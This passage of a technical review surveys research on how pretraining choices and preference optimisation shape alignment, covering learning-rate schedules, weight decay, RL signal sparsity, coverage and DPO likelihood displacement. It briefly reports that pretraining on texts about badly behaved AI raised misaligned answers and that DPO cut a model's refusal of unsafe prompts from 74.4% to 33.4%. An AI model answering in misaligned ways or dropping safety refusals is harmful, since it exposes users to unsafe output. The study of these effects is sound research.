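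A more direct test is to change the learning-rate schedule and keep the data fixed. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained an 8B model at a constant rate, then mid-trained two versions of it on the same data, one at a constant rate and one with the rate falling to zero. The version with the falling rate scored 2.1 points higher on average before SFT but 2.5 points lower after it. With a 1B model, the falling-rate version scored 0.1 points higher before SFT and 0.8 points lower after it.

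Yano and colleagues tried a wide range of SFT learning rates and used the best one for each model, so the reversal doesn't come from a rate that happened to suit one version. But they tested the base models on question answering and common sense, and the fine-tuned ones on instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. Part of the reversal could come from this difference in benchmarks.

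They also compared a constant learning rate with six falling schedules, without mid-training. The constant-rate 8B model was 0.8 points behind the best of the others before SFT and 1.1 points ahead afterward. The 1B model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 points ahead, a lead too small to mean much by itself.

Watts and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule in their 60-million-parameter models and got similar results. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance between learning new code and keeping old skills. Higher peak rates also improved that balance, even when they made the base model worse.

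Their other method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), targets curvature directly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, but it roughly doubles the computation. In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after pretraining with the ordinary optimizer and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, although both models learned the code equally well. The SAM models also forgot less when the researchers compared base models with equal pretraining loss, so the benefit didn't come just from SAM training more slowly.

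To save compute, they tried SAM only in the mid-training of OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version averaged 42.9 on a set of benchmarks and the ordinary version 43.2. The SAM version forgot 31% less than the ordinary version after SFT on a mathematics dataset, and 35% less after SFT on Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset. The paper's results section lists a fourth dataset, on music, among the successes, but its conclusion lists it as a failure.

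Changes to fine-tuning can also limit the damage. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models to the same training loss at different learning rates, and the lower rates caused less forgetting. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining does less harm if fine-tuning keeps mixing in some pretraining text, or shifts gradually from the pretraining objective to the instruction data. Ouyang and colleagues had already mixed in pretraining data to reduce InstructGPT's alignment tax.

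### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, in proportion to its size. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1 for language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different weight decay strengths, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The table compares the strength that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

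| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the best setting for the base model was too weak for the fine-tuned one. In the fifth, the 4B model, Han and colleagues tried only three strengths (0, 0.1 and 1.0), so they could easily have missed a difference. For OLMo-2 with 140 tokens per parameter, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.3 made the pretraining loss slightly worse, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved the results after fine-tuning.

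Han and colleagues tested whether the benefit of stronger pretraining weight decay depends on the fine-tuning settings. They took four versions of OLMo-2-1B, pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter with different weight decay. They fine-tuned each version on two datasets with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning weight decay, which made 216 fine-tuned models. Stronger pretraining weight decay gave better results across these settings.

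In models with longer pretraining, stronger weight decay also lowered accuracy before fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per parameter, OLMo-2's average on general benchmarks was 61% with a strength of 0.1, 60% with 0.3 and 56% with 1.0. Han and colleagues say that weight decay doesn't seem to affect these scores, which is true of their shorter runs but hard to reconcile with this five-point drop. They also found that the models that learned most in fine-tuning sometimes forgot more. Their experiment mainly concerns plasticity, and a setting that improves it may not reduce forgetting, which is the main concern of the work on overtraining.

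It isn't clear why weight decay helps. A simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the internal representations of models trained with stronger decay, and those models overfitted their training text less. Either effect could make fine-tuning easier, but Han and colleagues changed only weight decay, so they can't tell which of its effects is responsible.

### What the pretraining text contains

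Models pretrained on the same amount of text with the same settings can respond differently to alignment, depending on what the text contains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew everything the model had seen. A program generated each problem as a chain of operations, then put it into words using a setting such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of these problems and counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

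In one experiment, researchers pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two operations in a second. They varied the second setting's share of the pretraining data, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, with half of the problems from each setting. When that share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve problems in the second setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, although it had seen only two-operation ones in pretraining. A small number of simple examples was therefore enough for it to transfer what it had learned in the other setting.

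This result suggests one way two base models that look alike could respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. A difference of less than one percentage point in the pretraining data separated failure from success. A developer who doesn't know what a model was pretrained on could detect that difference in advance only by testing the model on the setting in question.

A second experiment varied the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems. After pretraining on problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on problems in that range but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. Whether reinforcement learning appears to add ability or only to make existing ability more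 reliable therefore depends partly on how much of the test the pretraining covered.

Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems of 11 to 14 operations for both. Spending most of the budget on mid-training and a little on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. For problems of 15 to 20 operations, a short mid-training followed by much more reinforcement learning worked best, and beat reinforcement learning alone. These results are consistent with the improvement Wang and colleagues got from mid-training Llama, but Zhang and colleagues also controlled all the earlier data.

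Pretraining data can also determine which answer format reinforcement learning favors. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical datasets whose solutions had different formats. Reinforcement learning then largely eliminated all but one of those formats. Models of different sizes could settle on different formats even after pretraining on the same mixture, so the favored format isn't always the most common one in the data. Reinforcement learning that helps one model could therefore harm another, if it favors a format in which the second model is less accurate or one that the grading program can't read.

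The effect extends beyond reasoning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much text about AI behavior a 6.9B model saw in pretraining. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well reduced the base model's rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Identical later training narrowed these differences but didn't remove them. The intervention lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

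Some base models already refuse harmful requests before any alignment, probably because their pretraining text includes conversations with AI assistants or other text in which people turn down such requests. This makes it harder to attribute an aligned model's refusals to alignment alone. CodeLlama-70B, for example, may already have tended to refuse security questions before Meta's safety training. Testing its base model on the same questions would show whether it did.

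### Larger models and the share of code

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than those developers now release. Zhang and colleagues' models have 100 million parameters, Springer and colleagues' controlled runs go up to 90 million, and Han and colleagues' largest model has 4 billion. Yano and colleagues' 8B model is the main exception, and its result suggests that the learning-rate schedule still has an effect at that size. Han and colleagues expect that in very large models with very long pretraining, a better base model may be worth more than greater plasticity.

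The later training is also narrower than what developers do in practice. The studies of token budget, learning rate and weight decay all used SFT. Watts and colleagues leave open whether lower curvature would help with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Curvature might matter less with those methods, for example if the penalty for moving away from the reference model already keeps the weight changes small.

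None of these experiments varies the share of ordinary program code in pretraining and then aligns the resulting models. Aligning Llama 2 and Code Llama in the same way would not fully settle whether code makes a model harder to align. The work on overtraining shows that if Code Llama forgot more, its longer training or its learning-rate schedule could be responsible rather than the code. A fairer comparison would replace ordinary text with code and keep the total number of tokens and the schedule the same.

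## Why the base model must already produce some correct answers

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a difference of less than one percentage point in the pretraining text determined whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve problems in a new setting. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning makes answers the model already produces more likely. If no sampled answer is correct, there is nothing to reward. A model's support for a task is how often it produces complete correct answers within the number of samples that training can draw. Low support explains many cases in which reinforcement learning fails to help, but it is much less useful for explaining why alignment sometimes makes a model worse.

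### When every answer in a group fails

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the rule by which GRPO calculates an answer's advantage, the number that determines how strongly the update favors or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight versions of the list function pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing function has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage rises to 2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If none passes, every reward equals the mean, so all eight advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The penalty for moving away from the reference model still applies, but it can only pull the model back toward where it started. The reward also contributes nothing if all eight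 pass, but then the model has little left to learn from that request.

The failed answers may differ in ways that a human teacher would find useful. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight attempts in which four ran out of space without ever running any code and a fifth ran out after one failed call to the code interpreter. In the other three, the model used up all its turns and settled on a faulty algorithm. GRPO provided no training signal from the group because all eight attempts had a reward of zero.

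If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G answers contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows. At a success rate of 0.003, all eight answers fail with probability 0.997^8, or 0.976, which leaves 2.4% of groups with anything to learn from. Below a success rate of about 0.083, most groups of eight carry no signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) puts the share of groups without a signal at 85% at the worst point of training.

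Larger groups help little when the total number of answers is fixed. At a success rate of 0.003, a group of 64 contains at least one success 17.5% of the time, but it takes eight times as many answers as a group of eight. From 8,000 answers, a trainer would get about 24 useful groups of eight or 22 useful groups of 64. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared groups of 5 and 64 on problems that a 1B model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. Both group sizes reached about the same final accuracy, but groups of 5 needed less computation.

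Some variants of GRPO try to deal with empty groups. DAPO detects groups with identical rewards and samples again, according to *EP-GRPO* (2026). This avoids wasted updates, but it can't help with a problem the model never solves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead gives the model the beginning of a known solution and lets it finish. In that study, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, and the partial solutions made a substantial fraction of the unsolved training problems learnable. Unlike ordinary RLVR, the method needs a written solution for each problem.

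In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the more of its training problems a checkpoint never answered correctly, the worse it did on tests, with a correlation of −0.86. This fits the theory that a base model must already produce some correct answers, but a model that is weak for any other reason would also fail more of its training problems.

### Equal loss, different coverage

The pretraining loss does not reveal whether a base model already produces some correct answers. Cross-entropy loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, and an average can hide a few very low probabilities.

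Two hypothetical models answer ten questions, each with one correct answer. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.61 on every question. Model B is certain of nine answers but gives the tenth a probability of 0.0067. A's loss is 0.5 on each question. B's loss is 0 on nine questions and 5 on the tenth, so it also averages 0.5. B has the higher pass@1 before alignment, 0.90 against 0.61, but reinforcement learning could plausibly take A to ten out of ten, because 98% of its groups of eight sampled answers would contain both successes and failures. B has nothing left to learn on nine questions, and only about 5% of its groups on the tenth would contain a correct answer to learn from.

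Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that separates the two models, called the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, π is the distribution that the pretraining data came from, y is a response drawn from π, and π̂ is the trained model. The ratio is how many times more likely y is under π than under π̂. The coverage profile is the share of responses for which this ratio is at least N, so lower is better. With N at 8, model A scores 0 because its ratio is 1.6 on every question. Model B scores 0.1 because its ratio on the tenth question is about 148. Differences in loss between models depend on the average logarithm of the ratio, while coverage depends on how often the ratio reaches N.

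Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to find good answers, when n is of the same order as N. Their main result is that training on next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect, and can do so faster than it improves the loss. When the model assigns a response a probability N times too low, that response adds at least log N to the model's loss compared with the true distribution, so the model that best fits the training data can't make errors that large on many responses. The upper bound on Cov_N shrinks with more data and doesn't have to grow with the length of the response, whereas the loss on a whole response generally does.

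The proof assumes that some setting of the model's weights would match the data source exactly and that alignment uses the same kind of prompts as pretraining. It also assumes that the data source produces good answers to the task reasonably often, because pretraining can't give a model coverage of something its data lacks.

In small models trained on a graph reasoning task, the average log ratio kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the average log ratio did. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore end up with a worse starting point for alignment.

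The necessity proof covers best-of-n sampling, so it applies most directly to methods such as BoNBoN that train on a model's own best answers. Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear. No one can calculate the coverage profile of an ordinary language model, because the true probabilities of its data source are unknown. Researchers use pass@k with a large k as a rough substitute.

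### The cost of learning in the worst case

A later result applies to reinforcement learning itself, though in a simplified model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, asked how many times a learner must have an answer checked before it becomes reliable. They call each check a reward query. If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least α, the number of queries needed to bring the error down to ε is roughly

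(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ measures how clearly the correct next token can be separated from the others. The cost is manageable when α is 0.003, since 1/α is only 333. If the base model does no better than guessing, α is 1/k^N for an answer of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. With 32 tokens and answers of 128 tokens, the sizes in one of their experiments, that makes 1/α roughly 10^193.

To cut the error over a whole set of prompts, the learner has to succeed on some of the prompts that the base model handles worst. Model B, for example, must learn the tenth question to get its error rate below 10%, and the number of queries this takes is proportional to 1/0.0067, or about 150. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no learning algorithm can avoid this scaling in the worst case, so the number of queries may grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Better pretraining can't guarantee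 fewer queries either, unless it has enough labelled examples to reach the desired error rate without reinforcement learning.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Training changes only the final layer, so the model's internal features stay fixed. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, a fixed set of weights can always separate the correct next token from the rest by the margin γ, and the reward checks only the finished response. Programming is more forgiving in at least one way, because many different functions would pass the tests for the list task. Real problems may also overlap enough for progress on one to help with another. The theorem shows that reinforcement learning can be impractical without support, but not how often this happens with real models.

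The barrier disappears if a reward is available after every token. In the worst case, the number of queries then grows with N × k, which is 4,096 for the sizes above. In the experiment, 4 of 32 groups of similar prompts started with a probability of a correct answer below 10^−12. Rewards for finished answers never improved these groups, while rewards for each correct token did.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500, using 64 answers per problem. On the hardest problems, neither version gave a correct answer, which they take as evidence that alignment had not extended the model's support. However, 64 samples are too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from a very low one. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would fail all 64 about 94% of the time.

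### Two operations and their combination

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether a model can learn to combine skills that it has only used separately. The task has two operations on a string of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to the result gives 12134. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including at least one of each, and a program checks every intermediate string and the final answer.

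Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then applied the same GRPO procedure to every version. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning, and the "after" scores are averaged over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
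| F, then 100 combinations | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.003, 0.172 | 0.001, 0.234 | 0.005, 0.399 |
| F and G separately | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.476 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 0.064, 0.452 | 0.548, 0.979 | 0.046, 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 0.751, 0.988 | 0.960, 0.989 | 0.192, 0.868 |

After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation perfectly, but none solved a combined problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then did not improve the two Qwen models. With just 100 examples of combinations, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose to 0.064 before reinforcement learning and 0.452 after it.

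Gemma improved without any such examples, although its test score had also been zero. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. The test set was too small to reveal this. If the same share of test problems had been solvable, a set of 150 would have contained no solvable problems about 64% of the time. Gemma therefore fits the theory, but Qu gives no matching count for the two Qwen models, so we don't know whether they solved fewer training prompts.

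Skill at the separate operations was a poor predictor of whether reinforcement learning would help. The versions trained on F and then 300 combinations still scored almost zero on G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved under reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges the experiment doesn't show that measuring the separate skills adds anything to measuring support.

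A model's correct answers can also be concentrated on a few problems, which an average doesn't show. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen3-1.7B version that scored 0.003 had solved only 5 of the 150 test problems at least once, succeeding in roughly 9% of attempts on those five. But a model evidently doesn't need to produce correct answers to every problem beforehand, as long as it produces some to related ones, because training on those can help with similar problems. For the version that learned both operations and then saw 100 combinations, the share of test problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 18% to 48%.

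### Changing the starting probability directly

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained four models to produce a particular film quote. They gave a reward of 1 only when the whole quote appeared, minus a penalty for rambling. Qwen2-7B produced the quote 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never produced the quote in 10,000 samples, either before or after training.

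The researchers then used supervised training to raise or lower the starting probability. When they raised it to between 8% and 43%, all four models ended above 92%, but when they lowered it to zero, none learned the quote. This is better evidence than a comparison of model families, because the same model succeeded or failed depending on its starting probability.

The relationship is less clear in their second task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one AIME 2025 problem in 3.9% of attempts, slightly more often than Qwen2-7B had produced the quote, but reinforcement learning raised this to only 10.2%. Clay and colleagues attribute the small gain to the lack of positive examples. Yet at 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so a low starting rate can't be the whole explanation.

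Partial credit worked much better. When a language model awarded points for five known steps of the solution, the success rate on the AIME problem reached 92.2%. For the film quote, a reward based on how closely the output matched the quote raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50%. The researchers conclude that such rewards can teach a model behavior for which it has almost no support, as the theory of token-by-token rewards suggests. However, the model already solved the AIME problem occasionally. A version trained to avoid the correct answer earned more and more partial credit, but its success rate stayed at zero. The AIME experiment also used a single problem for both training and testing, and its reward required knowing the solution in advance.

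### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

A model can produce enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to work even early in pretraining. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied GRPO to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning when SFT used one worked solution per problem. The base checkpoints had eight solved examples in their prompts and the trained models had none, so the improvement isn't just from learning the expected format.

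On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning lagged behind the two-stage method. To close the gap, the researchers tried a 4B model, which had higher scores before reinforcement learning but didn't gain more from it. They also added 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the 1B model's pretraining, which produced much larger gains. Over a billion of those tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so the benefit may not extend far beyond such problems. Still, like the experiments with mid-training Llama on mathematics, this result suggests that suitable text can matter more than model size.

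Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base checkpoint. When applied after SFT on the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions during SFT, which left less to discover. If so, the common finding that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more reliable may be partly due to the SFT that usually precedes it.

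### Losses despite support

If no group of sampled answers contains a correct one, the reward doesn't change the model, and its score should stay about the same. The theory that the base model must already produce some correct answers therefore predicts a failure to improve more readily than a decline.

Some of the runs that Bansal and colleagues trained from early checkpoints failed, and the published gains come from the successful ones. Two runs from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens began with the same support and differed only in their random seed. One improved substantially, while the other barely improved in pass@1 and got worse in pass@32. The reward included a small amount for using the right format, and the failed run's score on held-out problems levelled off at what the format alone could earn. A format reward can provide a usable training signal even when every answer in a group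 is wrong, but the model learns nothing from it about solving the problem. The two runs had nearly identical training rewards, so the failure was not visible in those rewards.

A model that already produces many correct answers can still degrade if the reward is misleading. Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to an OLMo 3 model that had already been through SFT, using 100 mathematics prompts. Its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while its general knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%. With 10,000 prompts on mixed subjects, its scores collapsed on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. Random rewards almost always differ within a group of answers, so the model kept receiving updates unrelated to whether its answers were right.

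The theory mostly doesn't cover SFT and DPO, because their training answers can come from another model or a human. A lack of correct answers also can't explain the losses in the ten-model alignment study, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already solve most of the HumanEval problems before its score fell. To explain its decline, we need to look at how training changes the probability of answers the model could already write.

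## How preference optimisation can make correct answers less likely

DPO's training objective can improve while the model becomes less likely to write the correct answer. Researchers have measured this in several model families, including code models. This is one way a model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct could start failing problems it previously solved. It is harder to establish why the effect would be larger in one model than in another.

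### A loss that depends only on a gap

Each DPO training pair has a request x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Rafailov and colleagues define the loss, which training tries to reduce, as the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the frozen reference gives it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is the same one that, in RLHF, weights the penalty for moving away from the reference.

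An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for anything as long as a function, so natural logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen function a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. The model being trained starts as a copy of the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Training then lowers the chosen function to −25 and the rejected one to −40. The log ratios are now −5 and −18, a gap of 13. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(1.3), or about 0.241.

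The DPO loss has fallen a lot, but the model is now about 148 times (e^5) less likely to write the chosen function. The loss would be exactly the same if the chosen function's log-probability had risen from −20 to −7 and the rejected one's had stayed at −22.

DPO can make correct answers less likely because its loss contains no information about any answer outside the pair being compared. This follows from how Rafailov and colleagues derived the method. Under the RLHF objective, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Converting this to a probability requires dividing by a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. The sum then cancels, so DPO takes little compute, but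 the cancellation also removes all other answers from the loss.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use an example with three possible answers to show how DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The reference model gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the third 0, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. A model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss just as well as one that always gives the first. RLHF would rule this out, because its penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite.

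### Where the lost probability goes

When both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability "likelihood displacement". This displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same function with different variable names. The paper calls it "catastrophic" if the probability moves to much worse answers.

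The catastrophic kind occurred in experiments where each training run used a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When OLMo-1B was trained with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never", its average probability of "No" across ten runs with different prompts fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

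The explanation lies in the model's last layer, which holds a vector for every token and scores each token by how well its vector matches the model's internal state. DPO pushes that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector were a single number measuring how affirmative the word is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the push is −1 − (−2) = +1, which adds 1 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from "No" and 2 from "Never". "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real vectors have many dimensions, so the outcome is usually harder to predict.

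For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. It adds up the model's internal states over all the tokens of each answer, which gives one vector for the chosen answer (H_w) and one for the rejected answer (H_l). The score is then

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

If H_w is (3, 1), an identical H_l gives a score of 10 − 10 = 0, while an H_l of (1, 3) gives 6 − 10 = −4. If the rejected answer's H_l is (6, 2), which points in the same direction as H_w but is twice as long, the score is 20 − 10 = 10. Higher scores should mean more displacement.

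To test this, they ranked the pairs in a general chat dataset by score and ran DPO separately on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model they tried, the chosen answers lost more log-probability when the subset's scores were higher. In the subset with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more likely.

The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the preferred and rejected answers were often similar, like "No" and "Never". Training reduced the model's refusal rate on those prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

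Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain this differently in *3D-Properties*. They calculate how steeply the loss changes with each answer's probability, and find that the slope for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x), the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's. In the worked example, this factor rises from about 7 before training to over 3 million after it. They conclude that DPO ends up merely suppressing rejected answers, and that chosen answers also become less likely because they share tokens and patterns with the rejected ones. The lost probability, they argue, spreads over answers outside the training data.

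Yan and colleagues' calculation exaggerates the imbalance because a slope measured against a tiny probability is always steep, and training adjusts the model's weights, not the probabilities directly. Measured against log-probabilities, the two slopes are equal and opposite. In the example, each has a size of 0.5β before training and 0.21β after. Yan and colleagues say that training a separate reward model avoids the imbalance, but they measure that case against reward scores, and DPO's slopes are also balanced when measured that way. Any asymmetry must come from how the probabilities respond to changes in the weights, which Razin and colleagues analyse.

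Yan and colleagues reproduced the pattern they describe in a simulation. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen answers first became more likely, then less likely, while the two unseen answers gained probability. Training made up to 2,000 passes over the same pairs, whereas DPO on a language model typically makes about one. They acknowledge that the extra passes amplify the effect.

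### Two programs that share most of their text

Correct and faulty programs can be almost identical. In the list task, the correct function might keep an item if `i % 2 == 0` and the faulty one if `i % 2 == 1`, with every other character the same. Such pairs seem especially risky given Yan and colleagues' argument about shared tokens, but only some of the shared text affects the DPO loss.

The tokens before the first difference follow the same text in both functions, so their probabilities are equal and cancel out of the gap. At the difference itself, DPO raises the probability of 0 relative to 1, as intended. The tokens after it are the same in both functions, but DPO pushes their probability up after the 0 and down after the 1. The model's internal states at these points are probably almost the same in both functions, so the downward push could also make the tokens less likely after the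 0, and the model would get worse at finishing a correct function it has begun. This follows from the form of the loss, but Yan and colleagues did not test it on code.

CHES supports the same conclusion. If the vectors H_w and H_l have equal length, the score can't exceed zero and reaches zero only when they are identical, so near-identical functions score close to the maximum. However, Razin and colleagues tested edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and it did not predict displacement. They used chat data, where two answers are seldom as similar as two versions of a function. The special risk for code pairs is therefore plausible but unproven.

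In *SelfCodeAlign*, whose method the ten-model study adapted, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) used supervised training to fine-tune CodeQwen1.5-7B only on answers that had failed their tests. The model's score on the stricter version of HumanEval still rose from 45.7% to 57.9%, compared with 65.2% for training on passing answers. Some of the failing answers were probably correct, since the model wrote the tests itself. Even so, much of a failing program seems to be worth imitating, and DPO uses the whole program as the rejected answer.

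Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, measured displacement on code. They trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,500 pairs and checked the log-probabilities of 500 of them every 100 updates. SFT made the chosen programs more likely, while DPO made them less likely, whether or not SFT came first. DPO lowered the probability of the rejected programs even more. The lost probability went to the output that was already most likely under the model, whereas Yan and colleagues propose that it scatters randomly across unseen answers.

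### DPO and PPO on competition problems

Xu and colleagues (2024) found an extreme failure of DPO on code when they compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard in RLHF. They had Code Llama 34B write 1,000 programs for each problem in CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, and submit ten that passed the public tests. The model solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After one pass of DPO, it solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code.

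Such output is consistent with displacement onto bad answers, but Xu and colleagues report no log-probabilities that would confirm it. The correct and incorrect programs in the DPO pairs came from the dataset, not from the model. With an iterative version of DPO, which builds new pairs in successive rounds, the model solved 3.2%, still far below its score after SFT.

Before tuning, PPO also reduced correctness. On the introductory problems in APPS, another collection of programming tasks, PPO with a small batch size cut the 34B model's pass@5 from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%. The paper's tuning experiments concentrate on PPO, so its comparison of PPO with DPO is partly between a carefully tuned method and a less carefully tuned one. Other groups have since improved CodeLlama's correctness with DPO, so DPO doesn't always fail on code.

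### Why one model loses more than another

Razin and colleagues used the same DPO procedure to train three models to prefer "Yes" over "No", with very different results. The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27 in OLMo-1B, from 0.99 to 0.77 in Gemma-2B, and from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B. The starting probability can't explain the difference, since Gemma and Llama both began at 0.99. A large fall in the chosen answer's probability doesn't by itself mean that a model has got worse. In all three models, the probability went mostly to harmless variants such as "yes".

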